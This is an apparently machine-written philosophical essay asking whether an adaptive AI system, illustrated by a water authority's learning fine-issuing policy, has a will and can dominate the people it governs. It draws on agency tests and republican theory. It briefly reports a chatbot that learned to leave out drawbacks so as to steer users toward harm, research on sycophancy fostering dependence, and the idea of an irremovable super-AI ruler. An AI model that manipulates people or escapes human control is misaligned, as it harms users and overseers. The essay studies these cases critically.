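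The experimental evidence for this is still thin. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and the conversations were only two turns long. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

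There is evidence that chatbots change real people, but not that they have learned to do so for a reward. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The same answers increased people's trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. If a company then trained its chatbot on these people's ratings, it would be rewarding answers that had helped make them dependent.

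Measurements from deployed systems often can't show whether a system is serving people or changing them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that developers trained on users' behaviour. In live tests, this training increased time spent in the app by 0.3% and time spent watching by 0.6%. The recommender may have found videos that people liked better, or it may have made them more inclined to keep watching. Either would produce the same figures.

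*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that telling a system to give people what they want is ambiguous when the system can affect what they want. The paper represents a person's preferences by a function $R_\theta$ that scores outcomes, where $\theta$ stands for what the person cares about at the time. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so the same outcome can be bad by a person's earlier preferences and good by her later ones.

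For example, a family that loves its garden might let it die after a few fines and eventually stop minding. The authority's low limit harmed the family if we go by what it wanted at the start, but not if we go by what it wants now. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. For instance, an authority that could never risk influencing what households want might be unable to send them letters.

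## Tests for whether a responsive system has a will

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter tests than responsiveness, which even drug-resistant bacteria show. Most of these tests are for agency or intention rather than will itself, and they give conflicting results for quite simple machines. The river and the water authority are good test cases. Version A of the authority follows a published schedule, version B sets each limit at nine-tenths of a frozen model's forecast, and version C learns by trial and error which treatment of each household saves the most water.

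### Plans and explanations

For Pettit, an agent uses representations to achieve a goal reliably as circumstances vary. The river has no representations. Version A registers the date, but its schedule would still allow 400 litres a day if a drought emptied the reservoir in May. Version B represents each household's likely use but doesn't work toward a goal, because it never checks whether its limits saved any water. In both versions, the agent is the office that runs the software. Version C fits the definition because it keeps saving water when households change their habits.

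Pettit also distinguishes plan-making agents from plan-taking ones. A plan-making agent works out what to do across a fairly open range of circumstances, as a town council does when it tries to reduce dangers on the roads, in the schools and at the beach. A plan-taking agent has a ready plan for each of a few situations and only needs to recognise which one has come up. His example is the team of life-savers the council hires, who know what to do about a rip current or a swimmer with cramp.

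If engineers froze version C after training, it would be a plan-taker that sends letters to houses and fines to flats. While it is still learning, it does a little more, but it can choose only from the measures its engineers gave it. A current language model that could write to households, adjust valves and order repairs would be much closer to the council. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reserves the word "agency" for systems like this, which generate courses of action as they go in an environment that nobody has fully specified.

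In earlier work, Pettit allowed only plan-makers to have a will. He now drops that restriction, and he thinks life-savers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So having only ready-made plans would not disqualify an AI ruler, although it would have to meet Pettit's other conditions, such as being aware of its power.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) says that a system with free will must act on goals and beliefs, have alternatives to choose from, and have goals and beliefs that make the difference to what it does. He tests for this by asking whether we need to describe the system in this way to understand and predict its behaviour. Hydraulics is enough for the river, a calendar for version A, and arithmetic for version B. In a real valley, version C's policy might be an enormous table of numbers, and "it does whatever saves most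 water" would predict its behaviour much better than the table, especially after people changed their habits. That explanation assumes that the system could have sent a letter instead of a fine, so List thinks that if we accept the explanation, we should also accept that the system has alternatives. He doesn't require the system to be unpredictable or its algorithm to be indeterministic.

A critic could reply that talk of goals is merely convenient, because version C is really a mechanism. List answers that people are also mechanisms at the level of neurons, and that nobody can explain an election at that level. It is harder to say who must find explanation by goals indispensable. An engineer with the code of a small version C could predict its behavior from its learning rule alone, but a household could not. If better tools let engineers predict a large version this way, the system might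 lose its will by List's test even though nothing had changed for the households. List could perhaps reply that the engineers would still need the goal to explain why the system's choices form a pattern.

### Agents, devices and degrees

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison of explanations into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer who starts with even odds then applies Bayes' rule:

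$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same average over the device descriptions. A falling stone is clearly a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

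Suppose we watch version C deal with five houses and five flats, and it sends letters to all the houses and fines all the flats. On the agent description, it picks whichever measure saves more water, apart from slips at an unknown rate. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of ten correct choices is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{11}.$$

If we describe version C as a device, it fines houses at one unknown rate and flats at another, and the probability of the observed fines is $\frac16 \times \frac16 = \frac{1}{36}$. The probability that version C is an agent is therefore about 0.77. With fifty houses and fifty flats, it would be 0.96.

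These figures depend heavily on the observer's starting assumptions. If we had started with ten equally likely goals, and the other nine fitted badly, the result for ten homes would be only about 0.25. A clerk with a card reading "letters to houses, fines to flats" would also behave exactly like version C and get the same score, unless the observer knew about the card. Orseau and his co-authors accept that their definition is relative to the observer. But a household has good reason to care whether it faces a clerk following a card or a system that may treat it differently next month, and it could not find out by watching ten decisions.

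MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask for a degree instead of a verdict. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse runs towards cheese 80% of the time when it could go left or right. Its score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac12 \approx 0.19.$$

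A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that ran at random would score 0.

If version C fines flats but tries a letter one time in five, it too scores 0.19 for saving water in the flats. Once frozen, it scores 0.69. The learning version scores lower because its experiments look like mistakes. Version A allows the higher limit for eight months of the year and the lower one for four. If those are its only options and the lower limit always saves the same amount, it scores about 0.06. Version B's limits follow what people already use, so a wish to save water would not predict them well either. Such a wish would not help predict the river's flow, because the flow follows the rain.

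The score also depends on which goal is measured. Version A gets the full 0.69 for the goal of keeping to its own schedule, as would any system that never departs from a fixed rule. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goals outside the system's own actions. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody thought to measure the goal the system is pursuing.

### Cutting the link between fines and water use

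*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on experiment, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper introduces the test with the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a mouse that knows the cheese is usually on the right goes right, but goes left once it learns that the cheese has moved.

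To try this in the valley, suppose a charity starts refunding every fine the next morning, so fines no longer save any water. Letters to flats still save 2 litres a day. The refunds don't affect the river or version A's schedule.

The equivalent experiment for Version B, which issues no fines, is to wedge its valves open so that its limits no longer affect how much water people use. Households then use more water, the forecasts rise, and the limits rise with them. Version B fails the test because it still sets limits by the same rule, which now allows more water just when a system trying to save water would look for another method.

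Version C passes. It moves each estimate halfway towards the latest result, so each fine that saves no water halves its estimate of what fining a flat saves. After three such fines, the estimate has fallen from 15 litres to 1.875, which is less than the 2 litres that a letter saves, and the system normally goes back to letters. It fined the flats because fines saved water, in the sense that it stopped when they no longer did.

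Cutting other links shows more exactly what the system pursues. Version C would behave the same if the water people saved leaked away before reaching the reservoir, but it would stop adapting to the real effect of fines if the meters jammed at one reading. So its goal is lower meter readings, and real savings matter only as a means to that. A family that ran a pipe around its meter would do as well under version C as one that took shorter showers.

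Passing the test does not show that a system rules anybody, since an irrigation pump that learned how fast soil dries would pass too. For dependence on people, the important link is between the treatment and how people respond to it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender whose designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it has no incentive to change those opinions. But if the designers built that model from past users' clicks, people's reactions to recommendations will have shaped the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. The researchers conclude that such a system can still influence people in a goal-directed way.

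A population of bacteria, taken together with the process of selection, seems to pass Kenton's test. Drug resistance spreads through a hospital because it helps bacteria survive, and if it stopped helping, selection would stop favouring it. Anyone who denies that bacteria have a will therefore needs a stricter test, such as one that requires the ability to give up an immediate gain for a later one. Version C lacks that ability while its score covers only the current month.

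### The system or its training

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy is not.

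If engineers froze version C in September and the refunds began in October, it would go on fining the flats to no effect, because it adapted only during training. (It would also keep its 0.69 on MacDermott's measure, which gives the same score for always choosing the worse option as for always choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this.) A tenant in October is much like the prisoner whose gaoler has thrown away the key. She is fined because of how people like her once reacted, but nothing she does now will change the policy.

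Version B's training also adapted, but only to make its forecasts more accurate. If households with large gardens had used less water than others, training would have given gardens a different weight. The training never responded to whether a limit saved water, because the engineers chose the nine-tenths figure themselves.

Freezing a system matters less if it is soon retrained. Meta retrains its anti-scraping models every day, so under a similar system, a household's reactions would affect the policy by the next morning. That delay probably matters more to the household than whether an engineer would call the system frozen.

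Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton's definition and note that language models adapt to what is in the conversation while their parameters stay the same. If an official told such a model that a charity was refunding the fines, it would presumably switch to letters at once. The adaptation here lies in the deployed system, so a household could also tell the model the same thing, whether or not it was true.

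Miehling and colleagues describe this kind of agency as autonomy over means, which is weaker than autonomy over ends. Version C could still have a will of its own even though engineers gave it its goal. A bailiff who collects debts for a landlord didn't choose his goal either, but the tenants still depend on how he decides to collect them.

### Means and side effects

A system can pursue a goal without intending everything it brings about. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that separates intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose nothing by switching to a different action that was certain to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would no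 longer want the fire if he could have the money without it. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

The definition can be applied to a version C whose score covers a whole year. A letter saves 12 litres a day, and a fine saves 8, or 15 once three fines have made the household anxious. Summed over twelve months, fines score 159 and letters 144. Sending letters for three months and then fines for nine would normally score 3 × 12 + 3 × 8 + 6 × 15 = 150, which is less than fining all year. If the household were certain to be anxious after three months anyway, the same plan would score 3 × 12 + 9 × 15 = 171, which is more than fining all year. The system therefore issues the early fines partly to make the household anxious, so it intends the anxiety. If the fines also made the family quarrel, the quarrels would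 be a side effect, because guaranteeing them would give the system no reason to change its plan.

Saying that a system intends anxiety may seem odd when it has no record of anyone's feelings. Ward and colleagues tie intention to what the agent believes. In one of their examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend that death, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is. By the same reasoning, version C intends at most what its records represent, which may be only that fines work better after the third month.

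The paper also gives a purely behavioural definition, which infers intention from how a system would adapt. The two definitions agree if the agent always adapts in the best way and only to gain something. On the behavioural definition, version C does intend the anxiety. The household's situation is the same on either definition, since the household gets the early fines because of the effect they have on it.

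Lawyers also use a broader concept, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law and philosophy to rate a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Version C with a monthly score would presumably rate high for purpose but low for foresight, because it takes nothing beyond the next reading into account.

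### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents at all. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, they represent a system by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They prove that any such behaviour is an optimal way to pursue some goal in some environment that the system might "believe" it is in. If the behaviour is deterministic, there is even a goal and a set of beliefs for which it is the only optimal behaviour. Version A, for example, acts perfectly rationally if it believes that a single departure from the schedule would ruin everything forever. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, says that this work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

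The result is also a problem for Kenton's test. Version C changes its policy but never the rule by which it learns. If we describe it as a single function from the whole history of meter readings to the next measure, it is as fixed as version B. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's method needs someone to label by hand which variables belong to the rules and which to the events those rules govern.

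McGregor and colleagues' framework finds every permissible description of a system but cannot yet rank them, and they suspect that descriptions like the one of version A will rarely explain anything. "It tries to save water" still fits version C and not version A. The valley's households need to know whether the fines would stop if fines stopped working, and they could tell from the refunds without settling whether version A is an agent in some trivial sense. The objection is a good reason to distrust the label "agent", but the two versions would still affect the households differently.

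*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour is circular and risks confusing mimicry with agency, so we should look at the mechanism instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that a system with the wrong internal objective may behave well only because good behaviour is useful to it.

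In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of its internal states as beliefs. These beliefs must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires and lead to the best action for some goal. Unlike Kenton, they ignore how the system came into being. Version C would probably fail this test because it moves its estimate halfway towards the latest reading, which Bayes' rule does not generally prescribe. Most people would probably fail too, and Biehl and Virgo don't claim that every agent is rational in this way.

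Examining a ruler's internal workings helps a great deal in predicting what it will do in new conditions, but it matters less to the person who has to deal with the ruler now. If a machine perfectly imitated an official who went easy on people who begged, people would have the same reason to beg the machine as to beg the official.

### Rousseau's ingenious machine

Rousseau would probably have classed an AI ruler among things. In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he calls an animal an "ingenious machine" to which nature has given senses. He allows that animals have ideas and even combine them, so humans differ from them in this respect only in degree. But he holds that nature alone produces an animal's actions, whereas a human being contributes to his own as a free agent, because he feels the same impulses and knows that he can resist them. Rousseau thinks mechanics may explain the senses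 and the formation of ideas, but not the power of willing.

On this view, neither a machine nor a wolf has a will, however cleverly it responds, and depending on either one is depending on a thing.

Rousseau's illustration doesn't suit an adaptive machine very well, though. He says a pigeon would starve beside a dish of the best meat, and a cat on a heap of fruit, although either could live on the food if it thought to try it. In his view, an animal can't depart from its rule even when that would help it. This is almost the failing that Kenton's test is meant to detect, and version C doesn't have it, because it learns by trying other measures. Rousseau also thinks that only humans can keep improving themselves, while an animal is after a few months what it will be all its life, which hardly describes a system that retrains every day.

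These similarities don't give version C free will in Rousseau's sense, which also requires an awareness of being free. But the harm he describes in *Emile* doesn't depend entirely on that awareness. If a machine's treatment of people varies with what they show it, they will learn to manage it as they learn to manage a master, whatever they believe about free will.

Rousseau's metaphysics matters more for the other half of his claim, that dependence on men depraves the master along with the slave. Version C can't become vain or need its subjects' admiration, though the officials who own it still can. Rousseau also thinks that people resent ill will more than hardship, and a household convinced that nobody chose to fine it might well resent the fine less.

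### Consciousness and reasons

List notes that most earlier writers on free will in AI set more demanding conditions than he does. Some seem to require special, human-like internal states. A common version of this demand is that only conscious things can have a will. If that is right and version C is not conscious, it is a mistake to call its policy a will.

Consciousness matters to the harm of being insulted. Rousseau thought the baby in *Emile* who choked with rage after a nurse slapped him was reacting to an insult, and a system that feels nothing can't despise anyone. But a tenant who has to guess what will lead to a fine needs to be just as careful even if nobody feels contempt for her. Pettit's account also doesn't require a town council to have a consciousness of its own, although its members are conscious.

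Another view is that only someone who can answer for their reasons has a will. We can ask an official why he cut off a family's water, tell him he has misjudged them, and expect him to defend the decision or change it. Version C can't take part in this kind of exchange. A language model can produce reasons when asked, but they may not be the ones that determined its decision.

This condition might disqualify version C from having a will, but it would not make the system any easier to live under. A tenant who can't get an answer lacks one of the few protections she would have against an official. Sparrow complained that inscrutable decisions become arbitrary, and that complaint is strongest when nobody can answer for them. So although this objection bears on the harm of dependence, it weakens the case for counting AI rule as harmless necessity.

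The tests' results differ most for version C once engineers have frozen it. The scores in the table are for saving water, and those for version C cover only the flats.

| Test | River | Version A | Version B | Version C, frozen | Version C, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit: does it control for a goal, guided by representations? | No | No | No | Yes, as a plan-taker | Yes, with a little plan-making |
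| List: do we need its goals to explain it? | No | No | No | Perhaps, if the policy is large | Probably, if the valley is large |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | Device | Device | Device | Agent, if the observer suspects the goal | Agent, if the observer suspects the goal |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how goal-directed is it? | About 0 | 0.06 | Low | 0.69 | 0.19, with one trial in five |
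| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | No | No, though its training adapted for accuracy | No, though its training adapted for savings | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues: does it intend people to use less? | No | No | No | Only through its training | Yes, judging by behaviour |
| Rousseau's *Discourse*: does it have free will? | No | No | No | No | No |

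## When no human intends the outcome

While it is still learning, Version C fines a tenant in one of the valley's flats because fines have reduced water use in flats before. Nobody at the authority chose to fine her. If the system is an agent, as several tests suggest, she may be subject to its will. If it is not, she may be subject to the will of the officials who control it, or to nobody's will at all. Even if she is subject to nobody's will, her fine isn't automatically an impersonal necessity like frost, because people built the system and it reacts to her.

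### What the officials know and can change

Suppose first that the officials know that version C fines the flats and that they could stop this by changing its objective. They leave it alone because the reservoir is full. For Pettit, domination lies in having the power to interfere, so the officials dominate the tenant even though they never chose the fines. The tenant's treatment depends on what they are content to allow. That would change only if voters, a court or some other check on their power could make them change the objective.

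Officials who don't know what the system is doing are harder to classify. Pettit holds that a dominator must know that it has the power to interfere, although its victim need not know this. He argues that people who don't know they have the means to interfere are, strictly speaking, unable to do so, and that they have "a material power of interfering but not a power of interference, period".

Whether the officials dominate the tenant depends on what they don't know. An official who never reads the reports may not know that the flats receive fines, but he knows that he runs a system that can issue them and that he could redirect it. He is aware of his power, so he dominates the tenant. But suppose the authority bought version C as a forecasting package, and nobody there realises that it sends fines through the billing company. The officials could stop the fines, but on Pettit's account they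 have no power over the tenant until they find out.

This result is slightly awkward, since the tenant would lose some of her freedom as soon as somebody opened the manual. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book criticises republican theories of freedom, objects to a similar argument about groups that don't realise what they could do together. As Pettit reports, Kolodny says that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that the power is likely to come to light. Pettit accepts the second point, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin. Pettit's condition might also seem to give officials a reason to avoid finding out what they control, though officials who do this usually know that they control something.

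There may also be nobody who can change the objective. If the officials locked it and destroyed the means of unlocking it, the tenant is much like the prisoner whose gaoler threw away the key, and her fine still results from somebody's decision. But a system can also be left with nobody in charge without anyone deciding that it should be. The board that set the objective may have dissolved, leaving one contractor with the meters, another with the billing and another with the software. They could change the objective only by acting together.

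The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Keith Dowding's observation that some coalition of people could always stop a given person from doing a given thing. If that possibility were enough for domination, no one could escape it. Pettit replies that an agent able to interfere must already exist, and that it isn't enough that one might come into existence.

The political theorist Frank Lovett adds that a group can dominate as a "latent team" if its members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Students in an ordinary class could throw their professor out, but they aren't a latent team because none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. Diners in an expensive restaurant are one, because they can expect each other's support if they want a homeless man removed. The contractors are like the students unless they have some arrangement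 for acting together, so an orphaned system may leave the tenant with no human dominator even though people maintain every part of it.

### The people behind the system

Lovett agrees with Pettit that only an agent can dominate. The agent must be able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and "to be dominated is to have a master". On this view, version C is a tool of the authority, and the tenant's complaint is against the people who use it.

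*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025), a dissertation on AI and republican freedom, explains how people can hold power through a system whose behaviour none of them determines. It borrows Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of dependence. If one person can't do what her goal requires, and another can do it for her, she depends on him and he thereby has power over her. A loan applicant can't approve her own loan, but a bank using an algorithm can. Likewise, the tenant can't cancel her own fine. Maas attributes the power to a system's developers and deployers together, because no single programmer or manager accounts for what the system does.

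The lack of intention makes matters worse on this account. A learning system's behaviour is only loosely connected to its designers' decisions, and its workings are hard to inspect, so there may be no individual the tenant could fairly hold responsible. An official who meant to fine the flats would at least have to defend the policy. Maas uses "domination" to mean unaccountable power, so the authority can't clear itself by showing that nobody intended the fines.

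Maas is less clear on whether the machine itself can dominate. The published abstract *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) locates the arbitrary power "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". But in the corresponding dissertation chapter, Maas says that calling technology an agent that dominates is shorthand, because a system's output can't be separated from the people who develop, deploy and interpret it. Maas allows in a footnote that an algorithmic system may count as an agent because its state changes with the person it deals with. This condition is very weak, since a vending machine would also meet it.

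If the officials are the dominators, the remedy is to control them, and Pettit wants the people affected to have that control. Lovett's earlier work set a weaker standard, under which power is not arbitrary if commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. He accepted that even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. An authority that published version C's objective and bound itself never to depart from it might meet this standard. The tenant would then know that the system's objective was to save water, but not that it would fine her to do so.

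None of this helps her if no one is left in charge of the system. Lovett would presumably say that she has suffered a misfortune, or perhaps an injustice of some other kind.

### A friendly ruler that nobody can remove

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argued that this would be a bad outcome however kindly the machines treated us, because they would dominate us. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into steps. Freedom is worth wanting, and anyone who wants it has reason not to want a dominator. A super-AI would be a dominator even if it were friendly, so we have reason to hope there will never be one.

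A super-AI is an AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow thinks it would dominate us because it could interfere in our choices as it pleased, even if it never did. A friendly super-AI would still dominate us, just as a benevolent dictator would. Consulting us wouldn't be enough either, because the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a super-AI. He also questions whether an AI designed to be incapable of hostility would still be an agent, given such limits on its desires.

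Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligence that governs only a limited range of matters. Democracies already hand decisions to unelected bodies such as central banks, but legislatures can monitor those bodies and take the powers back. People could not properly monitor a ruler that understood them far better than they understood it, and they might not even be able to tell when its interference was arbitrary. Rost thinks that better institutions could keep such a ruler's remit narrow, but that the problem of domination needs new theory.

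Luck replies by putting God in place of the super-AI. He takes his conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist.

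A republican could accept that, but Luck prefers to revise the claim that freedom is worth wanting. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every civilisation that might threaten it. A super-AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attack. Luck thinks it would be better to have one that could act against those interests and would stop it. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, which means as free as possible while leaving room for something that would dominate us only for the right reasons. He compares this with parents' power over their children, though he admits that adults are not children.

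Luck's comparison between a super-AI and God gives limited support to the idea of AI as impersonal necessity. He accepts that a super-AI would dominate us and denies only that this must be bad, so he and Sparrow agree that we would be living under another agent's power. The comparison also gets much of its appeal from the fact that God is good by definition, and Luck says he isn't especially confident that a super-AI would be the right kind of agent.

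Version C is nothing like a super-AI, and the officials can switch it off unless it is orphaned. But the tenant cannot, and on Pettit's account she needs some control of her own. Similarly, tenants may still be at the mercy of a bailiff whom their landlord could dismiss. So if Version C is the kind of thing that can dominate anyone, it could dominate her alongside the officials, or by itself if it is orphaned.

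### Awareness in a machine

Version C fits Pettit's definition of an agent, but whether it is aware of its power to interfere is another matter.

Version C stores an estimate of how much a fine lowers a flat's meter readings, which is a record of its power in a thin sense. But Pettit counts an act as interference if it removes, replaces or misrepresents one of a person's options, or credibly threatens to. To be aware of having the power to interfere, a system would need to represent the tenant as choosing between, say, a long shower and a short one, and the fine as making the long one cost more. Version C only represents meter readings falling after fines, much as an irrigation pump might represent soil drying after sunshine.

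A language model in charge of the valley's water could come much closer. If an official asked what it could do about the tenant, it might list a fine among its options, predict that she would take shorter showers and point out that nobody would stop it. But that answer could have no bearing on its decisions. A better test is to change what it can do and see whether its plans change. If the authority withdrew the power to fine, version C would keep trying to issue fines until enough of them had failed. A system that was aware of its powers would stop planning and threatening fines as soon as it learned of the change. It could also make plans that rely on a power it had never used, such as cutting off the supply. This matters because a master can control people without carrying out a threat.

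The system might not have to be conscious to meet Pettit's condition. His reason for the condition is that people can't exercise a power they don't know about, and information can guide a machine's actions whether or not the machine experiences anything.

But if that is the reason, the condition fits version C badly. A man who doesn't know that a lever opens the sluice can't set out to flood a field with it. Similarly, a human official can't fine the flats reliably and for a purpose without being aware that the fines are interference, but version C can do so without representing them that way.

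Pettit could reply that interference must be done knowingly, though he acknowledges that some theorists, such as Philippe Van Parijs, disagree. In an article that Hamilton quotes, Pettit calls interference "a more or less intentional attempt" to worsen someone's choices. Hamilton gives the example of a Metro passenger who takes a seat several stops before the woman who always sits there gets on. He spoils her plans but does her no injustice.

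But the tenant's fine is different, because version C imposes it for the effect that fines have on people like her, whereas the passenger would have taken the seat whatever the effect on the other woman. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the awareness condition was designed for people, who can't use a power systematically without knowing about it, than that the fine is an accident like the lost seat. If Pettit's condition is applied strictly, however, version C does not dominate the tenant.

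### Domination without a dominator

Some theorists would say it is a mistake to look for a dominator. People made the laws, markets and customs they live under and could have made them differently, which is not true of the weather. These arrangements can therefore be unjust, and on this view they can also dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx as an example. Even if he thinks something else would be better, a producer in a competitive market has to make whatever is most profitable or lose out to rivals who do. This happens even if nobody wants it, and if he challenges his rivals with a better or cheaper product, he only keeps the market going.

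The closest parallel to version C is the algorithmic boss, a term from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. In some warehouses and delivery firms, algorithms assign work and cut the paid hours of workers who miss their targets, or even fire them. The algorithms set the efficiency standards themselves, and workers typically have no way to contest the decisions. According to the encyclopedia, this may resemble traditional mastery without a human master.

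Lovett's side answers that an employer installed the algorithm and could remove it, so the employer dominates the workers through it. Rafeeq Hasan, who rejects this approach, calls it "the facilitation view" because it treats social structures as only helping agents to dominate. The view seems right about most algorithmic bosses, but it is less convincing if any employer who removed the software would go bankrupt, because then the employer is also under pressure from the market.

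Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugger with a gun doesn't necessarily dominate his victim. Whether he does depends on the victim's standing in society. If the police would take her seriously, the mugger has merely exploited an opportunity. If they would ignore her because she is a woman, he dominates her. The social order that lets them ignore her also dominates her, even when no mugger is around.

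By this standard, whether the tenant's fine is domination depends on how officials handle her complaint. If they deal with complaints from flats as carefully as complaints from houses, the fine may be unfair, but it isn't domination. If they assume that people in flats are wasteful and ignore their letters, the tenants were already in a weak position before version C arrived, and would be in the same position under a fixed schedule that charged flats more. The structural complaint therefore doesn't depend on the system's responsiveness, although a learning system may be unusually good at identifying people who can't fight back.

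Maas ends up close to this position. He rejects the view that AI only worsens the domination of already marginalised groups, because systems such as ChatGPT have also disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters. He attributes digital domination to an economic order that lets innovators release new technology before there are rules for it. On this account, innovators dominate everyone in a digital society, including people no system currently affects, because the next innovation might affect them. Pettit's point about coalitions counts against that last step, since an innovator who may appear next year has no power over anybody yet. The tenant has a better case that she is dominated, because version C is already fining her.

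If version C is orphaned, the structural view can explain her complaint without attributing a will to a machine, but it then uses "domination" for something that needs no will. Her fine would depend on human arrangements that no one controls, which is neither of the two kinds of dependence Rousseau described.

### Inferiors and natural persons

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery and caste. As Pettit reports his view, the evil is subordination, in which one person ranks below another. It can come from being under someone's power, from having less power than others over third parties, or from receiving less regard for no good reason. Subordination also has to register with the people involved, as when the stronger party welcomes the difference or the weaker submits to it. It is less objectionable when brief, limited or easy to escape.

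Only "individual, natural persons" can stand in this relation, and Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to call someone a company's inferior. Pettit quotes him on the will of "a collective or artificial person", but there the phrase refers to bodies such as companies and states, not to AI. Still, the same reasoning would imply that the tenant can't be Version C's inferior, since it isn't a natural person, even if she fears it and plans her showers around it.

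Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but he thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable. If he is right, rule by an orphaned version C would be a different wrong from rule by a master, and probably a lesser one. Pettit replies that people under a master complain mainly about what the master can do to them and only secondarily about their rank, and a tenant who can't afford her fine has good reason to agree with him.

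Kolodny's view explains how version C might affect relations between neighbours, which the other views tend to miss. If people in the houses learned that the fines go mainly to flats, and began to look down on flat residents as people who respond only to punishment, some natural persons would rank below others. Version C would have helped to cause this even though it can't be anyone's superior. The officials could also subordinate the tenant if they knew about their power over her and enjoyed it.

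### Harm without intent in law

Legal systems have long dealt with harm that nobody intended. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and strict liability can apply even if they did. Other rules, including much of criminal law, depend on a person's state of mind and are difficult to apply to a machine.

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, where an agent is something that acts on another's behalf. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape it by having a program do an employee's work. Ayres and Balkin would therefore use objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The standards would apply to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use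 the programs, since programs are not themselves responsible actors. An authority that let a system experiment with fines on households of unequal means could probably have foreseen that poorer ones would suffer most.

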